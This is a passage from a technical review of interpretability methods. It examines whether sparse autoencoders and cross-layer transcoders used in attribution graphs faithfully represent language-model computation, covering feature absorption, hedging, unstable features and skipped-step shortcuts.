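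*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) suggests that reconstruction error is a poor guide to what attribution graphs leave out. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models for several open models by keeping only the strongest MLP neurons at each token and passing the result through a trained linear map. These replacements reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, yet their next-token predictions were closer to the original model's. Extra terms that improved the reconstruction did not improve the predictions. The linear map was trained partly to match those predictions, which gives it an advantage over any transcoder trained for reconstruction alone. Even so, some of the variance that dictionaries are trained to explain seems to have little effect on what the model does, and a large error node may sometimes matter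 less than its size suggests.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how transcoders and MLP blocks respond to very small changes in their inputs. For a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between their responses was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues measured, because it covers changes in every input direction, including many that the model may rarely use. Shabalin and Piotrowski also worked mainly with separate transcoders for each layer and only briefly with CLTs. But a low match is a bigger problem for the faithful-but-partial view than a large error node, because it concerns the part of the computation that the transcoder is supposed to have captured.

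## How sparse training can mix concepts inside a clean feature

Error nodes show that something is missing from an attribution graph, but the features a sparse dictionary does recover can also mislead, because its training favours a few tidy features whether or not the model has them. A graph built from such features could score high on completeness and still divide the computation into the wrong parts.

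### An early warning from SoLU

Anthropic met a version of this problem before sparse dictionaries became common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to train language models whose neurons would each respond to one thing. In the MLP blocks they replaced the usual activation function with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to one and gives the largest numbers most of the total. SoLU therefore leaves a large activation on a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged, but it shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature spread over many neurons loses most of its strength, so training should favor giving features their own neurons.

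SoLU alone made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU removed this performance loss. LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, so dividing the vector by four doesn't change the output. It could therefore restore a feature spread across many neurons after SoLU had shrunk it, provided that no strongly active neuron dominated the vector.

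In blind tests on models of five sizes, the researchers read the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of them. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In models with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

These judgements concerned activations before LayerNorm. For one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", a member of the team sorted about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm. The check was informal and not blind, but it fits the team's suspicion that superposition was getting through as small activations. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the blind test as well, because a neuron's strongest activations don't reliably represent the rest.

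A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to describe a language model without changing it, so it can't move superposition into another part of the model. But its training puts a similar pressure on its own features to be sparse, which can mix several concepts into one feature.

### Feature absorption

Suppose a model has a parent feature for "starts with S" and a child feature for the word "short". The parent is present whenever the child is, but it also appears without the child. Suppose too that the model represents each at strength 1 along its own direction, p for the parent and c for the child, and that p and c are perpendicular. The model has no superposition here, and an SAE with two dictionary features could represent both exactly.

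A different solution has a lower sparsity penalty. In a standard SAE, the penalty is the sum of the dictionary features' activations, and each feature's direction has length 1. (If the length were not fixed, the SAE could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer.) On the word "short", the model's activation is p + c. Two separate features reconstruct it with activations of 1 and 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single merged feature with direction (p + c)/√2 reconstructs it with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

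| Input | Separate features | Cost | With a merged feature | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | parent at 1 | 1 | parent at 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | parent at 1, child at 1 | 2 | merged at √2, parent silent | 1.41 |

Both solutions rebuild every input perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. If the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, merging lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27. The encoder only has to compute p − c for the parent, which is 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when the child is also present. The parent's dictionary feature then responds to every word that starts with S except "short".

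Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this "feature absorption" and proved that it lowers the training loss. Their proof lets the merged direction be longer than 1, so the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1. They also trained an SAE on four artificial features with the probabilities just given. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the merged solution.

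Absorption occurred even when the hierarchy was imperfect. In a test where the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's dictionary feature fired at only 0.67, instead of 1, when both were present. An SAE that limits the number of active features, without penalizing the size of their activations, also showed absorption. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) should be susceptible too, because the penalty Ameisen and colleagues use comes close to counting active features, and merging the parent and child cuts the count from two to one.

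### The letter missing from "short"

The example of "short" comes from a real SAE. Chanin and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples and then asked it for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples, to read that letter from the residual stream at the word. They then looked for the dictionary feature that did the same job in each SAE Google had published for the model, but no SAE matched the probe.

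In one layer-3 SAE, a feature responded to most words beginning with S. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, and anyone who looked at its top examples would have labelled it "starts with S". But it did not fire on "short"; a feature for variants of that word fired instead.

That second feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the stream. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from it, switching it off had almost no effect. So Gemma used the "starts with S" direction on this word as on others, but the SAE had included that direction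 in its "short" feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained on two other small models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. They also stopped counting at layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another token position.

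An attribution graph for this prompt would have an arrow from the "short" feature straight to the answer "S", with no "starts with S" feature in between. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the first letter of "short" separately, even though the arrow would have the right size and ablating the feature would confirm it. The Dallas example could have a similar problem. The shortcut past the Texas step may well be a second strategy, but Dallas nearly always implies Texas, and a Dallas feature that had absorbed part of the Texas direction would produce the same shortcut.

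First-letter features are unusually prone to absorption because a word always has the same first letter. Looser hierarchies should produce weaker absorption, as in the 95% toy example, and weak absorption is harder to notice.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both parent and child. When the dictionary is too small, concepts mix for a different reason, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced to the reconstruction error. A dictionary feature that represents one concept perfectly misses the other entirely, and squared error penalizes a few large errors more heavily than many small ones.

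The smallest case has one dictionary feature and the same two concepts as before, with the parent on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. If the feature points exactly along p, it leaves out c whenever the child is present, and the average squared error is 0.05. If it tilts toward c, with about 0.24 of c for each unit of p, it is slightly wrong on every input that contains the parent, but the average squared error falls to about 0.038. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE on these inputs, the feature contained about a quarter as much c as p.

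Hedging requires only that the concepts be correlated. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the dictionary feature for one picks up a negative component of the other. A heavier sparsity penalty didn't help for these concepts or for parent and child concepts, although it could prevent hedging between concepts with a weak positive correlation. A dictionary with enough features for both concepts learned both correctly.

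In language models, the team had to test for hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, added 64 new dictionary features, and then continued training both it and an unaltered copy. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose whatever belonged to the new ones. In one trial, a new feature responded to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for linking style sheets. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was much worse in the small dictionaries but occurred in all of them.

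A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging and increases absorption. The CLTs used for the published attribution graphs have millions of features, far more than any dictionary in these tests, so absorption is probably the bigger problem for them. Hedging should still occur wherever a CLT lacks a feature for a concept.

### Too few active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that L0, the number of dictionary features active at once, has a correct value, and that a dictionary with too low an L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between simplicity and accuracy.

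They first used five artificial features with perpendicular directions. Each was present 40% of the time, so two were active on average, and the first feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct solution. Training moved it away from that solution, and the dictionary features for the other four each took on part of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative part. They suggest that in a language model, a feature for French poetry might contain a bit of "not Harry Potter".

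A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. With L0 at 11, the SAE recovered all of them. At 18 it got many right but mixed some, and at 5 every dictionary feature was mixed. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare dictionaries by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct one. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary, including a CLT, has found the model's own features.

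Starting training with too low an L0 also left lasting errors. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong features, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 ended with the correct ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the same effect in language models by measuring how much the directions in a dictionary overlap. Features that contain pieces of the same concepts should overlap more, and in the toy model the overlap was lowest at the correct L0. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that L0 were also the best at detecting labelled concepts from a few features, across more than 100 tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

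The figure of 200 is less certain than the argument behind it. In the first-letter experiments, detection was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones, and the best value differed between letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others, so there may be no single L0 that suits every concept. They covered only a few layers, and they recommend their overlap measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one.

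The figure is also hard to apply to attribution graphs, because a CLT should need fewer active features than these SAEs. A CLT feature describes something that MLP blocks add to the stream, and it can serve several layers, whereas the SAEs describe everything the stream has accumulated. The research model's largest CLT averaged 88 active features, or about five per layer, which looks very low but may be enough.

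In one somewhat reassuring toy result, SAEs with a separately learned threshold for each feature, trained with a penalty of the same form as the CLT penalty, settled close to the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

If a dictionary listed the model's own features, dictionaries of different sizes or from different training runs should largely agree. Feature splitting was the first sign that they don't. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for ordinary text encoded in base64. Splitting by itself is fairly harmless, because the three features are still recognisable as parts of one concept.

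Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries more systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They took eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information. They found many features of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

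Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones at once, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate a possible explanation. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty falls from 2 to √2, as in absorption, but colour and shape needn't be related, and the dictionary only needs enough spare features to list the combinations.

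They then trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary, which broke many of them into recognisable parts. A feature for "Einstein", for instance, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries, which supports the idea that the larger ones contain combinations, but doesn't prove that GPT-2 lacks a separate Einstein direction. Such a direction might well overlap with "scientist", because the two have many of the same effects on what the model predicts next.

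Changing only the random seed is a stricter test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of features were shared for an SAE with 32,768 features on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for one with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B.

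Both figures come from SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. SAEs with the older penalty on total activation agreed more, and earlier studies of small dictionaries of that kind on GPT-2 found over 90% agreement. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

The features that didn't recur weren't simply noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, yet its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. The rarest features were the least likely to recur, which would fit if a model has far more features than any dictionary can hold and each run picks a different sample. But larger dictionaries should then agree more, since they sample more of the total, and they agreed less over the sizes that Paulo and Belrose tested. With nine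 seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a less worrying account of the disagreement. They estimated the chance that each dictionary feature would reappear in a new run, across several models, layers and SAE designs. The stable features carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

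In an artificial example with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that different training runs could find the same small subspace but describe it with different directions. This helps defenders of attribution graphs, who often group similar features into supernodes before drawing any conclusion, but it helps less when a conclusion rests on one named feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled *Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*, and by the same reasoning, a dictionary that works well in the model may still contain features that another run wouldn't find.

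### Matryoshka dictionaries

If flat dictionaries handle hierarchies badly, one remedy is to build a hierarchy into the training. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and others introduced in 2025, do this with nested groups, like Russian dolls. In one version, the first 128 features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to all 32,768. The training loss is the sum over the groups:

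loss = Σ over groups (reconstruction error of the group + its sparsity penalty)

This should keep "starts with S" active on "short". A small inner group has room for the general concept but not for thousands of individual words. If "starts with S" were inactive on "short", no other feature in that group would supply the missing direction, and the group's reconstruction would be less accurate.

*Feature Hedging* reports that Matryoshka SAEs solve absorption, but that their inner groups are prone to hedging because each is itself a very small dictionary. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the vector that detects the parent, whereas absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore weighted each group's loss separately so that the two effects might cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, one with a very heavily weighted inner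 group showed hedging, and one with an inner-group weight of 0.25 was nearly perfect.

On Gemma 2 2B the improvement was partial. The researchers made each group's weight a fixed fraction of the next larger group's. With a fraction of about 0.75, the SAE did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on tests of concept detection, feature splitting and targeted changes to the model, and it still did well on absorption. Larger fractions did better on a related test of removing unwanted concepts, and the team couldn't explain why. They say both faults remain, and no single weight can always cancel them for every feature.

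Other hierarchical methods are at an earlier stage. *A is for Absorption* suggests penalties that treat related features as a group, and second-level SAEs like the one that decomposed "Einstein". It also points out that after absorption, the vector that detects an affected feature no longer matches the vector the feature writes. Researchers might use that mismatch to find candidate hierarchies in a finished dictionary, but they would need to check them because mismatches can have other causes.

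### Whether several decompositions can be right

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for one correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, and are unsure whether a uniquely correct set of units exists. If some features are curved or occupy several dimensions, there may be no uniquely correct set of directions.

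Imperfect dictionaries can also be useful. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compared SAEs with dictionaries they built from labelled concepts. In the task they used, GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people receives a gift. Recent SAE designs were competitive at separating the relevant concepts and controlling the model's answer, even though SAEs tended to split what seemed to be one concept into many features and to favour concepts with large activations.

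The pluralist argument is convincing for descriptions of a state. "Blue" plus "square" and "blue square" both describe the same activation accurately, and which is better depends on what one wants to know. But the features in an attribution graph are also supposed to be steps in a computation. If a later layer responds to anything blue, a graph with a "blue" feature explains how the model will treat a blue circle, while a graph with only "blue square" doesn't. Both graphs would reproduce the original activation and pass a test that ablated their own features on the original prompt.

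Interventions that transfer features from one prompt to another can distinguish a feature for California from one for "Oakland and California". Lindsey and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they swapped California for Texas, but the mixed feature might also have passed, since it too would carry the California direction. A stricter test would take the California features from prompts about several unrelated cities and check that each set has the same effect and that none also introduces its own city.

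## How a sparse replacement can reach the same output by another route

An attribution graph could describe a different computation from the model's even if every dictionary feature stood for exactly one concept. Two sorting programs can return the same list through different steps, and a transcoder can likewise match an MLP block's outputs without computing them the same way. Training optimizes the transcoder for accurate outputs and few active features, so it does not favor the model's own method over a sparser one.

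In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) describes reaching the same output by a different computation as a problem that arose with the switch from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to transcoders. Olah thinks an SAE whose readable features reconstruct the activation may be awkward to use but won't mislead, because it only describes a state. A transcoder can misrepresent the model's computation, and the error may appear only on unusual inputs, where the two computations give different outputs.

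### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's example is a layer that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Olah trained transcoders to imitate this layer on inputs in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. With a tanh sparsity penalty, like the one used for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), they easily found the two units. Olah then added a special input, p, with a 1 in each of its first three places and 0 everywhere else, and repeated it in the training data. The layer treats p like any other input. But when p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature of roughly this form:

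contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

Here λ and b are constants. The feature fires on p and writes p, so Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers no longer fired on p.

The sparsity penalty favours this. On p, the layer's own method needs three active units, one for each 1. The datapoint feature produces the same output alone, so the transcoder uses two fewer active features every time p appears. Olah found that datapoint features depended on how often p recurred multiplied by how strongly training favoured sparsity.

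The real layer and the transcoder respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose λ is 1, b is 2, and only the datapoint feature is active near p. If the first number in the input drops from 1 to 0.9, the real layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. The transcoder's become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because all three depend on a single feature. The two give the same output on p, so comparing their outputs on the training data would not reveal the difference.

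Datapoint features can be accurate, since language models probably memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should then have features for them. But a reader can't tell from the feature alone whether the model or the transcoder memorised the text.

### Matching the model's derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the absolute-value layer, the Jacobian is diagonal, because each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

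‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating both tables in full at every training step would take too much compute. The penalty instead multiplies each table by a random vector v and compares the results, because the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖² is proportional to the sum of squared differences between the tables' entries. In the toy model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

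A transcoder can keep a penalty on total activation low by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the penalty, but they can still have large derivatives. A tanh penalty makes this harder.

Suppose a model uses superposition to spread one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten components would copy interference that researchers want to remove. A poor match could therefore mean that the transcoder uses the wrong method, or that it has left out some of the interference.

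Measurements on real models have this ambiguity. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the components they replace in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. Part of the mismatch is built in, because each active feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions.

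They tried replacing features with "transforms", each of which applies a whole matrix to the input when it is active:

output = Σ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × Mₜx

Here φ is a threshold function, eₜ and bₜ determine when transform t is active, and Mₜ is its matrix. With the same number of active units, the Jacobians matched substantially better. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these replacements also beat transcoders trained with about a thousand times as much computation. However, graphs with transforms are harder to read, and some transforms with many arrows respond to words such as "is" but have no clear role.

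Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features closely resembling a single MLP neuron were enough to reach the match of about 0.3 that they measured in Gemma 3 4B. All the other features together reached only about 0.05. Interference might explain some of the shortfall, but it is a weak explanation for why features meant to describe the computation contribute almost nothing to matching it. However, the measure covers only very small changes, so the other features might still predict the effects of larger ones.

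### Lookup tables for addition

Addition is a less artificial case in which different methods could produce the same answers. Attribution graphs for sums contain "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. In a review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations suggest that transcoders "shatter" this geometry. A transcoder may match the model's answer on every prompt without showing how the model's representations of different numbers fit together.

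Ameisen and colleagues give a reason to think that at least some of the lookup features are more than artefacts. Neurons and CLT features both add up separate contributions from two numbers and apply a threshold. For any such unit, the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions go into each pair. If the unit is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the others, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs an intermediate step, which lookup features could provide. They may describe the computation correctly at one level and still miss the larger pattern.

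### Two steps rewritten as one

A transcoder has limited room to compute differently from the model if it replaces one layer at a time and has to match the model's true state after each. Olah compares this to making two sorting programs agree on the contents of memory after every step, which would probably force them to use the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen this constraint, because features from any earlier layer can supply a layer's output.

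To see what CLTs do with this freedom, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network whose steps they knew because they had set the weights by hand. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

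g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The values g and h depend on c and d in the same way, so i is 1 only when both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the network has no superposition. It also can't get the answer without the intermediate step, and cutting the connection between its layers breaks it.

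Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network's activations perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read the intermediate values e, f, g and h, as the network does. But with enough features and enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features detected the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer. Another four detected pairs that matched and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. In a graph built from this CLT, the inputs would lead separately to the intermediate values and to the answer, with no arrow from the intermediate values to the answer.

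A simplified version of this lookup table shows how a shortcut can be sparser than the real circuit. The network has three active units when both pairs differ, one when only one pair differs and none when neither does, for an average of 1.25 over the 16 inputs. A table with one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any unit averages only 0.75 active features. The table replaces five units with 12 features, but a sparsity penalty counts only the active ones.

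The usual CLT penalty is also lower when one early feature writes to several later layers than when a separate feature writes to each, because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Four vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features, each writing one such vector at the same activation, would have a total length of 4. When a feature is strongly active, the tanh function further reduces the added penalty for writing to more layers.

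Lookup tables can't replace every deep computation, because they grow too large. With 20 pairs instead of two, the two-step circuit would need 41 units, while a table would need over a million features just for the inputs whose answer is yes. Lange and colleagues accept that shortcuts like theirs may not be feasible in larger problems. But a CLT only has to handle inputs that are common in its training data, and Olah's example shows that repetition makes a special-purpose feature worthwhile, so shortcuts should be most likely on text similar to those inputs.

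### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a full language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on GPT-2 small and found that its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained together on the same model had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers, while those of per-layer transcoders were spread fairly evenly across layers.

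These patterns fit the shortcut explanation, but they also fit a CLT that is working as intended. If a model computes something early and later layers only strengthen it, a CLT should represent it with one early feature. Ameisen and colleagues note that such strengthening is common, because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer and older information would otherwise fade in comparison. Counting early features therefore may not distinguish a legitimate merger from a skipped step.

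The concentration in the first layers also doesn't appear in every CLT. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token and let training divide them among the layers. Layer 16, in the part of the model that was hardest to reconstruct, got the most, about 14. But layer 3, which was easy to reconstruct, got almost as many, and the last layer got fewer than one on average. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high count in layer 3 and the low count in the last layer to the fact that early features can write efficiently to later layers. In these CLTs, then, some work moves to earlier layers, but it doesn't generally collapse into the first ones.

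Shabalin and Piotrowski found another possible sign in two publicly available CLTs. The less a feature resembled any single neuron in what it detected, the more of its output it tended to send to later layers. They take this as preliminary evidence that the model itself does not have these cross-layer connections. However, a feature that correctly combined what neurons in several layers do would probably not resemble any one of them either.

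The most detailed comparison concerns the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, Lange and colleagues found features for forms of "sell" and, separately, features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another such verb. On this account, the model combines general knowledge of grammar with a memorised correction. They found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the CLT's graph. There, the "sell" features connected mainly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers, which makes the prediction look like pure memorisation.

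Lange and colleagues have some evidence that the verb-list features are real. The features fired where expected in only 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, but in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers steered against the features, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and doing the same on a made-up licence also shifted the prediction towards "-ing" forms. These results suggest that the features are not part of a memorised licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT might still be right in this case and that the intermediate step might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

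Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a similar difference on their prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen. With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) showed none of this reinforcement. The researchers said that if the reinforcement also happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful to the model.

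### Whether unfamiliar inputs are the right test

In an online discussion of the Boolean network, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original network give different answers. The two agree on all 16 training inputs, but the network also accepts numbers other than +1 and −1. The reader thought this would be a simple test, and argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

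The simplified lookup table fails such a test. Its feature for the input (1, −1, 1, 1) can be ReLU(a − b + c + d − 3), which is active for that input and for none of the other 15. If a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are both 1, then in the real network e is 2 and the other first-layer units are 0, so i is 1. In the table, only the feature for (1, −1, 1, 1) is active. It writes the correct value of 2 for e but nothing for i, because the answer to its original input was no.

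The reply was that faithfulness requires more than agreement on unfamiliar inputs. If one program multiplies whole numbers by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, they will agree on every input. An account that attributed the wrong method to one of them would predict all its answers correctly but would still be false.

The right test depends on what a graph is for. If researchers only want to predict a model's outputs, unfamiliar inputs are a good test, and differences that never affect an output don't matter. But people also use graphs to judge whether a model did an intermediate calculation, or whether its written reasoning matches what it did internally. These questions are about the model's steps, and the answers can differ between two methods that produce identical outputs, so researchers have to intervene inside the model to tell the methods apart.

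Another reader asked whether it mattered that the CLT used one step, since a single layer can compute the whole function. It matters because the network doesn't compute the function that way, and the CLT was meant to show how the network does compute it.

### How to read a missing step

Replacing CLTs with per-layer transcoders would not solve the problem. Per-layer transcoders can learn datapoint features, and they can break a chain of explanation when one layer's transcoder misses a feature that the others have. Ameisen and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of replacement predicted the effects of changes to the research model, and found that they predicted the directions of the effects about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer after the change, but in the largest per-layer transcoders the errors then grew slightly faster. These averages give no general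 reason to trust one kind over the other, and they don't test whether a graph contains the right steps.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders are more useful together. Contributors to the review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath found that CLTs usually gave higher replacement scores, but that per-layer transcoders weren't dramatically worse. A second graph can therefore be good enough to show a step that the first has merged or skipped, and researchers can use disagreements between the two to decide where to intervene.

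CLTs might also be trained to take fewer shortcuts. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to four layers is penalized about as much as using four features. Another reader had already tried something similar on Qwen 3, but saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Lange and colleagues also propose letting each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. That would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip a step within its range.

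For now, a missing intermediate step in a published CLT graph is weak evidence that the model skipped it. Suppose that CLT graphs omit 40% of the steps that models take and never show a step that a model didn't take. If the model was initially equally likely to have taken or skipped a step, that step's absence from the graph raises the probability that the model skipped it from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 71%. The 40% is invented, and nobody has measured the true rate, but a higher rate would make a missing step even weaker evidence.

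A direct arrow from an early feature to the answer is also ambiguous. It may represent a real shortcut in the model, a signal that later layers only strengthened, or several steps that the CLT merged. Lange and colleagues suggest blocking what the earlier layer passes to the later one for that feature. If the behaviour survives, the layers were probably adding to the same feature independently. If it breaks, the later layer was using something the earlier one had computed.

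## The case that neurons hold little superposition to hide

Error nodes, absorbed features and skipped steps all come from training a second network to stand in for the language model. Several researchers argued in 2026 that this second network may be unnecessary, because many outputs can each be explained by a small number of the model's own MLP neurons, which are readable enough to use directly. If they are right, attribution graphs look simple largely because the models are simple, and researchers could draw similar graphs without the second network.

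Much of the field gave up on neurons because researchers found polysemantic ones. Defenders of neurons reply that earlier researchers measured the wrong quantity, used weak tools or misread their best-known examples. Most defenders don't deny that a model may use superposition elsewhere.

### Circuits built from neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of neurons with circuits of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons of this kind, but the gap closed after Arora and colleagues changed two things about the method.

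One change concerns what counts as a neuron. In Llama, as in most recent models, each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

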